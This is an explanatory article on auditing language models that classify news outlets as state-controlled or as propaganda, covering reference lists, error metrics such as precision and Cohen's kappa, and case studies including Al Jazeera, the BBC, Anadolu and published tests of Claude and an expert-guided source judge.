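# Auditing language models that label foreign media as state propaganda

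## What the label claims and how a model produces it

State-media labelling means classifying news outlets, or single articles, by their relation to a government. Social media companies, regulators and research institutes have done this by hand for years, using statutes, financial accounts and ownership records. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can produce the same sort of label in seconds from little more than an outlet's name. An auditor compares the model's labels with classifications that people made from evidence, counts the errors and checks which outlets were mislabelled.

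The labels have four main uses. AI companies can use them to rank sources, and *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), urges those companies to rank state-aligned media lower in chatbot answers. Developers can use them to filter training data, as the Ukrainian Lapa LLM team did for *lapa-v0.1.3-instruct* when it used models to score texts for propaganda and disinformation. Researchers use them to count propaganda among the sources that chatbots cite, as FDD did with labels from its own regional experts. Companies also use them in influence reports. The threat-intelligence firm Alethea, for example, counted roughly 700 mentions in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state-run media, a figure that depends on a list of which outlets belong to a state.

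### Five claims under one name

The Committee to Protect Journalists' article *Tech platforms struggle to label state-controlled media* (2020) quotes a Facebook manager as saying there was "no such thing as a collectively agreed upon definition" of state-controlled media. The term "state propaganda" is even less precise. An analyst who uses it may be making one or more of five claims, each of which needs its own proof: that a government funds the outlet, that a government controls it, that its articles favour a government, that its articles are false, or that it belongs to a covert operation.

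Funding is the easiest to establish, because accounts and funding laws usually settle it. The National Audit Office's *The BBC World Service's savings programmes* (2025) puts the World Service's budget for 2025–26 at £358 million, with £137 million from the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office and £221 million from the licence fee. The World Service is therefore state-funded, but it may not be predominantly state-funded. State Media Monitor, a research project that classifies state and public media worldwide, reserves that term in its typology, *The State Media Matrix*, for outlets that get at least half their annual budget from direct state support. The Foreign Office grant is 38 percent of the budget, so the World Service reaches that threshold only if the licence fee also counts as direct state support, which is a matter of definition.

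Control concerns who decides what the outlet publishes. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, examined this when it withdrew the UK licence of the Chinese channel CGTN (Ofcom, 2021). The company that held the licence did not choose the programmes and apparently employed nobody who did. A Global Editorial Board at a second company had the final word. That company's sole shareholder was China Central Television, which the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled. Ofcom also noted that British law does not bar state-funded organisations from holding a licence, so state funding alone would not have decided the case.

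Proving that a state does not control an outlet is harder. In *BBC World Service Objectives, Priorities and Targets*, Elmore (2026), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the BBC keeps full editorial and managerial independence over the World Service. That assurance comes from the service's funder, which does have one power over it. The National Audit Office records that, under the terms of the grant, the BBC cannot close an entire language service unless the Foreign Secretary agrees. Facebook published a stricter test in *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook* (Gleicher, 2020), which required a publisher to show a statute protecting its editorial independence, working internal procedures, and an outside body's finding that both operated in practice.

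Ownership records can also miss state control. State Media Monitor describes "captured private media", which a government steers without owning shares or formally appointing a board. Its example is Hungary, where it cites reports of government control over nearly 500 outlets through a foundation. A search of company registers would find no state owner there. Investigators have to prove control by documenting persistent, systematic interference in coverage, which takes time.

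A patient reader can tell from the text alone whether articles favour a government, without knowing who owns the outlet. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) assembled 118 million articles from state media and compared Russian with Ukrainian coverage of Crimea. In one pair of examples, Russian outlets wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. To look for such patterns at scale, the researchers had a model answer yes-or-no questions about each article, such as whether it described Crimea as part of Russia. Consistent answers across many articles would show that an outlet leans towards a government, but not that the government controls it, since a private newspaper can take its government's side out of conviction or to suit its readers.

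Showing that a story is false requires checking it against the documents, people and events it refers to. Alethea's *How State Actors and AI Slop Are Amplifying Data Center Revolt* attributes several fabricated stories about the Firebird data centre to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Other material in the same analysis was accurate. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, points out that the analysis included footage first aired by the American broadcaster PBS and reporting that began with Reuters, and objects to grouping this material with fabrications.

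An operation is covert when the people running it hide who they are. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and complained online about electricity prices. OpenAI had evidence that readers of the posts could not see. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, and uploaded work reports about avoiding detection. Some of the posts appeared beside links to legitimate news stories. A labeller that received only the text would have had little evidence of who wrote it.

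### From input to published figure

The analyst first chooses what to give the model. The simplest input is the outlet's name, which leaves the model to answer from what it learned in training. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) applies this approach to a related task, assessing outlets' political bias and factual reliability. The study used 18 handwritten questions about an outlet to prompt GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and tried a second set of prompts based on expert raters' guidelines. Separate text classifiers then processed the answers. The study's scores provide little evidence about how well models identify state control, but its stated assumption that the model already knows enough about the outlet applies to any labeller that uses only the name.

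A model may lack that knowledge or attach it to another outlet with a similar name. The knowledge can also go out of date. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from its independent categories to its controlled ones. A model trained mostly on earlier text could easily give the earlier answer. Li and colleagues note that this one change raised the controlled share of American state-media pages in their English data from zero to 58.3 percent.

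Article text is poor evidence of who runs a newsroom, though it is better for judging whether a piece favours a government. An analyst who wants to label control can let the model search the web for evidence of ownership, but the label then depends heavily on the quality of what the search returns. State Media Monitor's *Methodology* ranks annual reports and legal acts first as evidence on funding and governance, followed by press articles and academic or NGO reports, then interviews and investigative reporting. It credits an outlet with a safeguard only if the safeguard works in practice, but a search may return a statute and no evidence of whether anyone obeys it.

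The label also depends on how the prompt defines the category, and small differences in wording can change whether an outlet receives it. Facebook's 2020 definition covered outlets "wholly or partially under the editorial control of their government" and left out public service media. TikTok's *State-Affiliated Media Advertisers* at one point uses the phrase "editorial control or influence". Media Manipulation Casebook's *State-controlled media* uses the same phrase but excludes the BBC and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation because they keep their editorial freedom. A model given only the word "influence" might flag the World Service because of the condition in its grant, which a model given "editorial control" should not do. If the prompt contains only the words "state propaganda", the model has to choose its own definition, which may vary from one outlet to the next.

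The number of categories also matters. State Media Monitor uses seven levels, from state-controlled to independent public media. Li and colleagues merged these into two categories, one for the three most controlled levels and one for the other four, which suits a study of broad trends. In a labelling prompt, the same merger would give a Hungarian private newspaper and a Chinese party broadcaster the same label.

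The model then returns a label, and often a reason and a confidence figure. A yes-or-no format forces the model to guess when it cannot tell. Given a long list, the model may skip entries or return some that the analyst never supplied. The reason can help a checker spot an unsupported label, such as "state-controlled" justified only by "receives government funding". But the reason may be a plausible story written after the fact, and labels given with 90 percent confidence are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

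A human check can catch much of this if the checker has a reliable source to compare against. Li and colleagues asked a model for the web addresses of the channels and titles of 640 state media outlets, then verified every address by hand and searched for the right one where the model had failed, ending with 1,183 addresses. Checking an address is quick, but checking a control label may take an afternoon with a company register, so a hurried team will be tempted to review only the outlets that the model flagged. That review would find outlets flagged by mistake but not those the model should have flagged and didn't. The checker may also defer to the model, a tendency known as automation bias.

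Even when every label is right, errors can enter when someone turns the labels into a figure. A count depends on what is being counted. State Media Monitor counts an operator once however many channels it runs, while the 640 outlets in Li and colleagues' table own 1,910 channels, titles and other assets. The choice of denominator also matters. In the last English web crawl that Li and colleagues examined, from 2025, controlled outlets supplied 93 percent of state-media pages, while state media as a whole supplied 0.19 percent of all pages. Both figures are correct, and a headline could use either. The controlled share was near 60 percent until the middle of 2024. It jumped mainly because independent publishers blocked web crawlers and their pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed far less.

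### Labelling and repeating

Most audits of chatbots and propaganda measure whether a chatbot repeats a government's line when asked about a disputed event. Li and colleagues ran this kind of test with 720 queries about 251 disputed territories. They gave four older models state-media articles and asked which country each territory belonged to. Articles from one country's outlets moved the answers towards that country's claim, most strongly when they were in English.

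Nobody in that experiment asked the models who controlled the outlets. A model might correctly identify the Russian broadcaster RT when asked, yet still repeat an RT claim that a search tool returned. Another might never repeat propaganda but wrongly label many European public broadcasters as propaganda outlets. Citation counts such as FDD's measure which sources a chatbot chooses, not whether it can classify them. Repetition and citation rates therefore don't measure how often a model mislabels outlets.

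### Measuring the errors

Labelling errors are either misses or false alarms, and their effect depends on how common the category is. Suppose an analyst runs a labeller over 10,000 outlets, 500 of which are state-controlled according to a reliable reference list. The labeller correctly flags 90 percent of the state-controlled outlets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the independent ones.

| | Reference: controlled | Reference: independent | Total |
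|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller flags | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Labeller does not flag | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all outlets that are state-controlled, here 500 of 10,000, or 5 percent. Recall is the share of controlled outlets that the labeller flags (450 of 500, or 90 percent). The false positive rate is the share of independent outlets that it flags (475 of 9,500, or 5 percent). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (450 of 925, or 49 percent). Precision is this low because there are nineteen times as many independent outlets as controlled ones, so even a 5 percent false positive rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. An analyst who published the raw count of flags would report 925 controlled outlets when there are 500.

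The same labeller's precision varies with the base rate. State Media Monitor (2025) found only 94 editorially independent outlets among the roughly 640 on its worldwide list, so about 85 percent of the list is controlled. On that list, the labeller would make around 491 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, a precision of 99 percent. If it labelled each page of a web crawl in which one page in 500 belonged to the category, it would make 18 correct flags and 499 wrong ones in every 10,000 pages, a precision of about 3.5 percent. A developer who tested the labeller on the curated list and then used it to filter the crawl would greatly overestimate its precision there.

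Plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, does not reveal the problem. In the 10,000-outlet example it is 94.75 percent, while a useless labeller that called every outlet independent would score 95 percent.

Chance-corrected agreement deals with this by subtracting the matches that two sets of labels would produce if each kept its overall proportions but assigned labels at random. Cohen's kappa does so for two coders, here the model and the reference:

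kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The labeller flags 9.25 percent of outlets and the reference flags 5 percent, so they would agree on 86.7 percent of outlets by chance. Kappa is then (0.9475 − 0.8668) ÷ (1 − 0.8668), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the labeller that never flags anything gets 0.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which comes to about 0.60 in this example. It also works with more than two coders and with missing data, and it can take the order of categories into account. On a seven-level scale of state control, confusing two neighbouring levels then lowers alpha less than confusing the lowest level with the highest.

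All of these measures treat the reference label as the truth. A labeller that called the US Agency for Global Media independent in both 2024 and 2025 would have been right the first year and wrong the second, because State Media Monitor changed its classification.

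## How well models recognise state-controlled outlets

An auditor needs a reference list to score a model's labels, and the available lists measure different things. State Media Monitor classifies outlets by how far a government controls them. FDD lists outlets that, in its experts' judgement, promote a government's agenda. NewsGuard, an American company, rates news sites for reliability, and government departments apply their own legal definitions. A model's measured accuracy can therefore vary widely with the reference chosen.

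### How the reference lists decide

State Media Monitor places each outlet on one of seven levels using three criteria. It checks whether direct state support makes up at least half of the outlet's budget, and whether the government owns a majority of the outlet or appoints most of its board on political grounds. To judge whether journalists can make editorial decisions independently, it looks for statutes that bind the management and for independent oversight, such as an ombudsman or a programming council.

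| Level | Mostly state-funded | State-owned or state-governed | Editorial line under state control |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-controlled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captured public | No, or not proven | Yes | Yes |
| Captured private | Not required | No | Yes |
| Independent, state-funded and state-managed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent, state-funded | Yes | No | No |
| Independent, state-managed | No | Yes | No |
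| Independent public | No | No | No |

Li and colleagues' dataset, WorldStateMedia, sorts outlets into two groups by editorial control alone, which State Media Monitor calls the most difficult factor to assess. Funding and ownership are easier to look up but do not affect the label. State Media Monitor also warns in its typology that dividing state media into best and worst can be counterproductive.

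A model that checks only who owns and funds an outlet will get some cases wrong. State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in the Middle East and North Africa* (2026) lists only two outlets in the region as independent, Israel's public broadcaster Kan and its military radio station Galei Tzahal. The state funds and manages both, but the project judges that they make their own editorial decisions.

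Such exceptions are rare, which makes the two-way task easier than it looks. State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in Asia* (2026) covers 111 outlets, of which 102 fall into the three controlled levels. A model that called every Asian outlet on the list controlled would be right 92 percent of the time. Li and colleagues give page counts for 26 countries with large amounts of state media. In 21 of them, the English-language pages came either entirely from independent outlets, as in Britain, France and Germany, or entirely from controlled ones, as in Russia, China, Qatar and Singapore. A labeller that knew only each outlet's country could score very well on such a list.

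Results also depend on which year's reference labels are used. The Media and Journalism Research Center, the organisation behind State Media Monitor, gave Voice of America and Radio Free Europe as examples of independent outlets in *The State of State Media 2021* (2021), but moved their parent agency to the controlled side in 2025. Li and colleagues found that with the 2022 labels, the controlled share of state-media pages in English web crawls still rises steeply, from 33 percent in 2013 to 82 percent in 2025, but the 2025 labels give a final share of 93 percent.

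FDD's regional experts drew up their list by hand for a study of chatbot citations. They used the term "state-aligned" for media that repeat a government's agenda and lack editorial independence. The list includes obvious members such as China's Xinhua and Russia's TASS, but also embassies, the Kremlin's website, the Chinese constitution and The Palestine Chronicle, an American site that FDD links to Hamas and Iran. It omits RT and Voice of America. RT's absence suggests that the list covers only sources the chatbots cited, so an auditor can't take an outlet's absence to mean that FDD judged it independent.

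Legal designations are narrower still. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people and companies that do certain work in the United States for foreign principals to register with the Justice Department. China Daily Distribution Corporation's *Supplemental Statement* (2026), filed under the Act, covers the six months to the end of April 2026. The registrant is a New York company that distributes the newspaper, whose newsroom is in Beijing. Registration is good supporting evidence of a state connection, but the lack of it proves little, because most state broadcasters have no American company that would need to register. Some designations link outlets to bodies other than states. FDD notes that the State Department has classified the Lebanese channel Al Mayadeen as an affiliate of Hezbollah, a political party and armed group.

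### Four outlets compared

State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* (2024) puts Al Jazeera at the most controlled level, although the network says that Qatar's government neither owns nor controls it. According to the profile, corporate filings show that the emir owns the network outright. The Council of Ministers appoints the board, and the emir ratifies the appointments. The chairman and the director general both belong to the ruling family, and no Qatari statute protects the newsroom. The network covers other governments aggressively but leaves Qatar's politics largely alone. The US Justice Department has also determined that Qatar controls and funds the network, and FDD lists it as state-aligned.

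That agreement obscures a difference between Al Jazeera's Arabic and English channels. A 2021 academic study cited by State Media Monitor found that the Arabic channel followed unwritten guidelines in line with the Qatari government's preferences, while the English channel had developed internal guidelines to protect its independence. The reference labels both channels the same because it classifies the company. A model that labelled them differently would lose a point, though it might have described the two newsrooms more accurately.

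Channel News Asia belongs to Mediacorp, Singapore's national broadcaster. State Media Monitor's *Mediacorp* classifies the company as captured public, one step below the top level. The state investment company Temasek owns Mediacorp and appoints every director, and the finance minister owns Temasek. Journalists told State Media Monitor that editors vet politically sensitive material extensively before publication. The government also gives Mediacorp about S$380 million a year, but the company publishes no audited accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether that is more than half of its income. State Media Monitor says it would move Mediacorp to the top level if there were proof that it is.

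State Media Monitor was less strict about funding evidence for Al Jazeera than for Mediacorp, although neither publishes detailed accounts. It relied on outside estimates that the state often provides more than 90 percent of Al Jazeera's funding, but declined to use analysts' estimates of Mediacorp's commercial income because it could not verify them. This difference may be justified, since an estimate of 90 percent could be badly wrong and the state would still provide most of the money. Even so, a model that called Mediacorp's Channel News Asia "state-controlled" on the seven-level scale would be marked wrong because Mediacorp's detailed accounts are missing. The same answer would be marked right on the two-way scale, and FDD also counts the channel as state-aligned.

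Both schemes class the BBC as independent. State Media Monitor's *British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC)* reports that the licence fee supplied about 65 percent of the group's income in 2025–26. The project still places the BBC at the independent public level, so it evidently does not treat the fee as direct state support. Ministers have a formal role in appointing five of the fourteen board members, including the chair. The profile also notes that the BBC apologised for an edit of a Donald Trump speech that gave a mistaken impression, and that Ofcom ruled that a documentary about Gaza had materially misled viewers. State Media Monitor concluded that these failures do not by themselves establish government control of editorial decisions.

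Turkey's Anadolu Agency is harder to classify from official documents. State Media Monitor's *Anadolu Agency* records that the Treasury holds 47.75 percent of the shares and the agency itself holds 50.07 percent, so the government does not have a majority on paper. The Turkish constitution protects the agency's autonomy, and in 2020 the Constitutional Court struck down several powers that the president's communications office held over it. State Media Monitor still classes Anadolu as state-controlled because a statute gives the Treasury the right to benefit from the agency's own shares, most of the agency's money came from the communications office's budget, and in April 2026 the agency's head said it had to form part of that office's strategy.

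| Outlet | State Media Monitor | Two-way version | FDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Jazeera | State-controlled | Controlled | State-aligned |
| Channel News Asia | Captured public | Controlled | State-aligned |
| BBC | Independent public | Independent | Not state-aligned |
| Anadolu | State-controlled | Controlled | State-aligned |

On these four, FDD's list and the two-way version of State Media Monitor agree completely. They could easily disagree on an outlet like The Palestine Chronicle, where FDD relies on alleged ties and State Media Monitor would look for ownership, appointments and sustained interference. In *Anadolu Agency Media Bias*, the American ratings company AllSides rated the agency "Center" on its left–right scale after a review in March 2026. That rating describes political leaning, and a fully state-controlled outlet could receive it, so an auditor would be wrong to treat it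 as evidence of independence.

### Reliability and control

In a June 2026 dispute over China Daily, people treated a reliability score as a measure of state control. NewsGuard's journalists use nine criteria to give each publisher a score from 0 to 100, according to the company's *Report March 2026* (2026). In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, the Washington Free Beacon objected that China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department runs, scored 44.5, while the conservative American outlet Newsmax scored 20. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN also scored 44.5, and The Federalist scored 17.5.

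Most of the gap between the NewsGuard scores of China Daily and Newsmax comes from one pass-or-fail criterion worth 22 points, which China Daily passed and Newsmax failed. An outlet fails if it publishes so much false or egregiously misleading material that visitors risk being significantly misled on important topics. NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, told the Free Beacon that China Daily's false claims were not frequent enough for it to fail. He called the comparison cherry-picked, since Fox News and the New York Post both score well above China Daily. NewsGuard (2024) had used a similar defence in response to a letter from Brendan Carr, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, when it pointed out that Fox News outscored the left-leaning MSNBC.

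NewsGuard advises readers to proceed with caution when reading China Daily and describes misleading coverage of the Uyghurs that advances the government's views. It calls CGTN a mouthpiece of the Communist Party. An outlet's accuracy doesn't establish whether a government controls it, since a government newspaper can print mostly accurate reports about trade and weather, and a private channel can spread falsehoods without any government's help. If an auditor treated NewsGuard scores below 40 as a sign of state control, Newsmax would count as controlled and China Daily as independent, and a model that classified both correctly would be marked wrong twice.

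The critics have a stronger point about censorship. NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. Skibinski conceded that China Daily may publish falsehoods nobody can disprove, because China controls information so tightly. A government that suppresses evidence can therefore raise its own outlets' scores. NewsGuard replied that guessing would be worse, which is reasonable for a company that rates accuracy. Still, comparisons of scores across countries should account for checkers' unequal access to the facts.

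The Free Beacon has a stake in the dispute, because NewsGuard rates it 80 out of 100 and the article contests part of that assessment. NewsGuard agreed to remove a disputed example from the assessment. The effect on AI models is also smaller than the headline suggests. Skibinski said AI companies license only NewsGuard's data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, and Anthropic and Microsoft said they do not train models on NewsGuard data.

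### FDD's test of Claude

FDD's labelling test grew out of its citation study. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions each about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and requested sources for the answers. State-aligned sources appeared in 57 percent of the responses.

That figure depends heavily on the label for Al Jazeera. Three chatbots answering 180 questions give about 540 responses, so 57 percent is around 308. FDD counted 228 citations of Al Jazeera, so at most 228 responses cited it. Without Al Jazeera on the list, at least 80 responses would still cite a listed source. The figure could then be as low as 15 percent, or stay close to 57 percent if most of the responses that cited Al Jazeera also cited another listed source. Readers could work out the exact figure from FDD's published citation data.

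The memo's summary also describes the cited material as propaganda aligned with the interests of America's adversaries. But the list includes outlets from Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Kuwait, Singapore and NATO member Turkey. The number of state-aligned sources is therefore larger than the number of adversary-aligned ones, which FDD does not give.

The researchers then gave several models a list of all the cited media sources and asked which were state-aligned. FDD reports that the models repeatedly made mistakes, but it gives specific errors only for Claude. Claude missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns, and WAFA, the Palestinian Authority's news agency. It also missed The Palestine Chronicle and the Nigerian newspaper ThisDay, and it included Prensa Latina, Cuba's state news agency, which was not on the list.

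Missing Press TV is a serious error, because hardly any outlet is easier to classify. Claude may have failed to recognise it or skipped over it in a long list, and asking about Press TV alone would have distinguished between these explanations. Claude also included Prensa Latina, which is state-run but wasn't on the list it had been asked to sort. An automatic check against the input list would catch this error, but not the omission of Press TV.

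Claude was probably right to leave ThisDay, a Nigerian newspaper, off a list of state-controlled outlets, unless FDD can show that China controls it. FDD describes the paper as "part of China's Belt and Road News Network and run by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, but cites no source. Nduka Obaigbena, a Nigerian publisher, founded ThisDay in 1995 and has led it for most of its history. The Belt and Road News Network is an association of media organisations led by the party newspaper People's Daily. A Nigerian paper can belong to it, and even print Chinese material, without giving the party ownership, board appointments or a veto over its coverage. FDD would need evidence of one of these to show control, although regular use of Chinese state copy might still justify the label "state-aligned".

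FDD gives no error counts and does not report how many outlets each model labelled or how many of them were state-aligned, so nobody can calculate recall, precision or a false positive rate. The memo prints the questions from the citation study in full but not the labelling prompt, so readers can't tell whether the prompt defined "state-aligned". It also does not identify the version of Claude that did the labelling. The test shows that a widely used model could miss obvious outlets in late 2025 or early 2026. FDD has not published the numbers needed to support its broader conclusion that language models "cannot reliably identify state-aligned media".

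In FDD's citation study, Al Jazeera appeared in answers to 45 percent of the neutral Gaza questions when FDD queried the models through the developer interface, compared with 70 percent in the ordinary chat window. The models cited Anadolu twice through the developer interface and 14 times in the chat window. FDD could not explain the gap. Labels might also differ between interfaces, so an auditor should test the one that analysts use.

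### Forum AI's source judge

Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations of AI systems, has published the numbers that FDD's test lacks. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated judge that examines the sources chatbots cite in answers about the news. The judge assigns each source to one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and separately flags any that are state-controlled. The experts who wrote its standards define a state-controlled outlet as one with compromised editorial independence, such as RT, CGTN or Xinhua, and instruct the judge not to flag publicly funded broadcasters that make their own decisions, such as the BBC and Deutsche Welle.

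The researchers first checked whether people could apply this standard consistently. Two experts who had not helped to write it labelled the same sources separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The two experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of .93 for the state-control flag on about 230 sources that the team also used to tune the judge. Alpha fell to .69 on a fresh set of about 150 sources, just above the team's minimum of .67, with a 95 percent confidence interval of .52 to .83. Goldfarb and colleagues attribute the wide interval to the small number of state-controlled sources in the test set.

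They then compared the judge with the settled labels on 147 sources from the fresh set. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The judge scored .95 when state-controlled and other sources counted equally (the macro average) and .97 when each group counted in proportion to its size (the weighted average).

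Overall accuracy of 97 percent on 147 sources means the judge made four or five mistakes. The rounded averages for precision, recall and F1 are consistent only if about 25 of the sources were state-controlled and the judge missed four of them, while wrongly flagging none of the other 122 or so. Its recall was therefore about 84 percent, but with so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 94 percent.

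The judge raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 122 sources are too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 2.4 percent. If a labeller had that rate and 84 percent recall, only about 7 percent of its flags would be correct on a web crawl where one page in 500 comes from a controlled outlet. Some of the 147 citations may also come from the same outlet, so the judge may have recognised fewer different names than the citation count suggests.

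The human labels are less certain than the judge's score implies. An alpha of .69 with this mix of sources means that the two experts disagreed on roughly a dozen items, about three times as many as the judge got wrong. One senior expert decided each of those disagreements, and a different one might have decided some of them differently. The judge's score of .97 therefore measures how well it reproduced this panel's decisions. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether another panel of equally qualified experts would have labelled the items differently.

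The researchers compared the judge, which ran on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with two AI agents that worked without the experts' standards. These were a second copy of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both received a short description of the task and some example citations, but no correct labels. Each had to write its own scoring system for source quality and could revise it once. All three systems then tried to identify "bad sources". Agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was .79 for the guided judge, .30 for Codex and .03 for the unguided Claude Code, which is hardly better than chance.

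A low kappa does not show that Claude cannot recognise state media without expert help, because the experts' category of bad sources also included commercial content, informal sources and outlets writing outside their area of competence. An agent could recognise every state broadcaster in the set and still get a low kappa because it rated company blogs higher than the experts did. The agents also had to guess what the experts meant by quality. Each made up its own five-point scale, and neither was told that state control would count against a source.

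A fairer test of state-control knowledge would give an unguided model the published definition, a sentence or two with examples, and score it on that flag alone. Goldfarb and colleagues report no such test. If the model then matched the judge, most of the improvement would come from telling it what the category means, which any analyst can do for free. If it still fell short, the longer process of interviewing experts and tuning against their labels would explain the improvement. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that prompt engineering alone cannot replace expert reasoning, but they tested it weakly, with a single round of revision and without any correct answers.

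Forum AI has an interest in the answer because it builds expert-guided judges, and all five authors list the company as an affiliation. The paper argues that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, and the same objection applies here. The company sensibly keeps its test sets private so that AI developers cannot tune their models to them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking which four outlets the judge missed.

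### Famous and obscure outlets

Chatbots disproportionately cite outlets that publish a lot in English, and a model has probably read about those outlets. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* offers the best evidence here on how models handle less familiar outlets, although it did not test state control. Its reference labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that rates outlets, and covered 4,192 outlets for factual reliability and 2,142 for political leaning.

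Given only an outlet's name, the models were poor at classifying its reliability. The best, Meta's Llama 3 70B, put 56.5 percent of outlets in the correct one of three classes, slightly less than the 57.1 percent it would have scored by calling every outlet highly reliable. It was much better at classifying political leaning, getting 87.4 percent correct on a left, centre and right scale, so it clearly had some information about many of the outlets.

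Adding articles from the outlet raised Llama's accuracy on reliability to 68 percent but lowered its accuracy on political leaning to 75 percent. The researchers suggest that models struggle to judge an outlet's politics from one article at a time. State control is probably also hard to judge this way, since a report about an earthquake, for example, seldom shows who appoints the editor.

Breaking the question into parts worked better. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 where each outlet stood on 16 policy areas, such as taxes and immigration, using the definitions of left and right that Media Bias/Fact Check's raters follow. A classifier trained on the answers reached 93.5 percent. For reliability, a classifier trained on answers to the handwritten questions reached 80.6 percent. A system that labels state control could use the same method, asking separately about funding, board appointments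 and editorial interference before giving a verdict. However, the classifiers learned from thousands of labelled outlets, so an analyst who only rewrites the prompt should not expect the same gain.

The best systems made more mistakes on less popular sites, as ranked by Alexa Rank, a discontinued measure of web traffic. They were also more accurate on American outlets than on foreign ones. The paper presents both results as charts without error rates, and the two effects may overlap, since many of the foreign outlets could also be small. The models are old, and newer ones have probably been trained on more text about minor outlets. But they can still only reproduce information that someone has written down, and there may be none about a provincial newspaper with an undisclosed owner.

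This matters more for state control than for the ratings in the study. RT's relationship with the Kremlin is common knowledge. Much less has been written in English about who controls Serbia's Tanjug, a news agency that Li and colleagues list under a company called Tačno and place among the captured outlets. The same is probably true of captured private media in general. A test made up of famous broadcasters will therefore overstate how well a model would do on State Media Monitor's full list, and the model is likely to do worst on the outlets where an analyst most needs help.

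Web search should narrow the gap, because the model no longer has to rely on memory, but none of these three tests measures by how much. FDD does not state whether Claude could search while it sorted the list, the profiling study gave models only names or articles, and Goldfarb and colleagues do not compare their judge with and without search.

Search also introduces errors. For Anadolu, the shareholder register, the constitution and the court ruling are easy to find and point towards independence, while the evidence of control is scattered. Mediacorp is a similar case. Singapore's broadcasting code requires it to be impartial, but the regulator that enforces the code answers to a government ministry. A model that stopped at the first official documents could mislabel both outlets while citing accurate sources.

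## How well models judge propaganda from an article's text

An analyst who has an article but knows nothing about its publisher can ask a model three kinds of question about the text. In technique classification, the analyst asks which persuasion techniques the article uses, such as name-calling or appeals to fear. In narrative detection, the question is whether the article supports a story that a particular government promotes, for instance that sanctions on Russia mainly hurt Europe. In stance detection, it is whether the writer is for, against or neutral towards a given person, policy or claim.

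Identifying an article's persuasion techniques, narrative or stance does not establish who controls the outlet. Politicians and charities also use slogans and appeals to fear, and a columnist can oppose sanctions without any contact with Moscow. A state broadcaster can also publish football results that have none of these features.

### Persuasion techniques

In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) gave models whole news articles and asked which of 14 propaganda techniques each article contained. The articles came from a 2020 research competition, for which six professional annotators had marked the techniques. The researchers compared masked models, which learn by filling in hidden words, with causal models, the kind behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word. They trained the masked models further on labelled articles, but gave nearly all the causal models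 only a prompt.

The best masked model, DeBERTa V3 Large, reached an F1 of 0.632, almost the same as the 0.636 reached by the best causal model, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. Gemini found 78 percent of the techniques that the annotators had marked, but only 54 percent of the techniques it reported were correct. Creanga and colleagues present both scores as records, but they aren't directly comparable with the scores of the competition's original entrants, who classified short passages that someone had already picked out.

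A better baseline is a system that reports all 14 techniques for every article. The published error rates imply that the average article contained nearly five of them, or about a third. That system would therefore have perfect recall, 34 percent precision and an F1 of about 0.51. GPT-4.1 did little better when prompted to explain its answers, with 95 percent recall, 37 percent precision and an F1 of 0.53.

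Results also varied widely between techniques. Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 0.94 on loaded language, the most common technique in the collection, but 0.18 on bandwagon appeals, which urge readers to agree because everyone else does. The average article contained several techniques, so finding one is weak evidence that an article is propaganda and even weaker evidence that a state produced it.

People also find these judgements hard. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) compared two schemes for classifying tweets about the war in Ukraine. Annotators using an existing scheme, based on rhetorical devices, agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. With the researchers' own scheme, based on what a tweet was trying to achieve, such as shifting blame or confusing readers, the kappa was only 0.31.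 Annotators often disagreed because a tweet could plausibly have several aims at once.

The researchers then tested four small models on 200 tweets, half of them propaganda. Before training on labelled tweets, the models had weighted F1 scores between 0.38 and 0.55 when asked directly for one of six broad categories. After training on 210 labelled tweets, the best model reached 0.69. That score was on the labelling scheme on which people agreed less, but scores that counted every category equally were nearly always higher on the other scheme.

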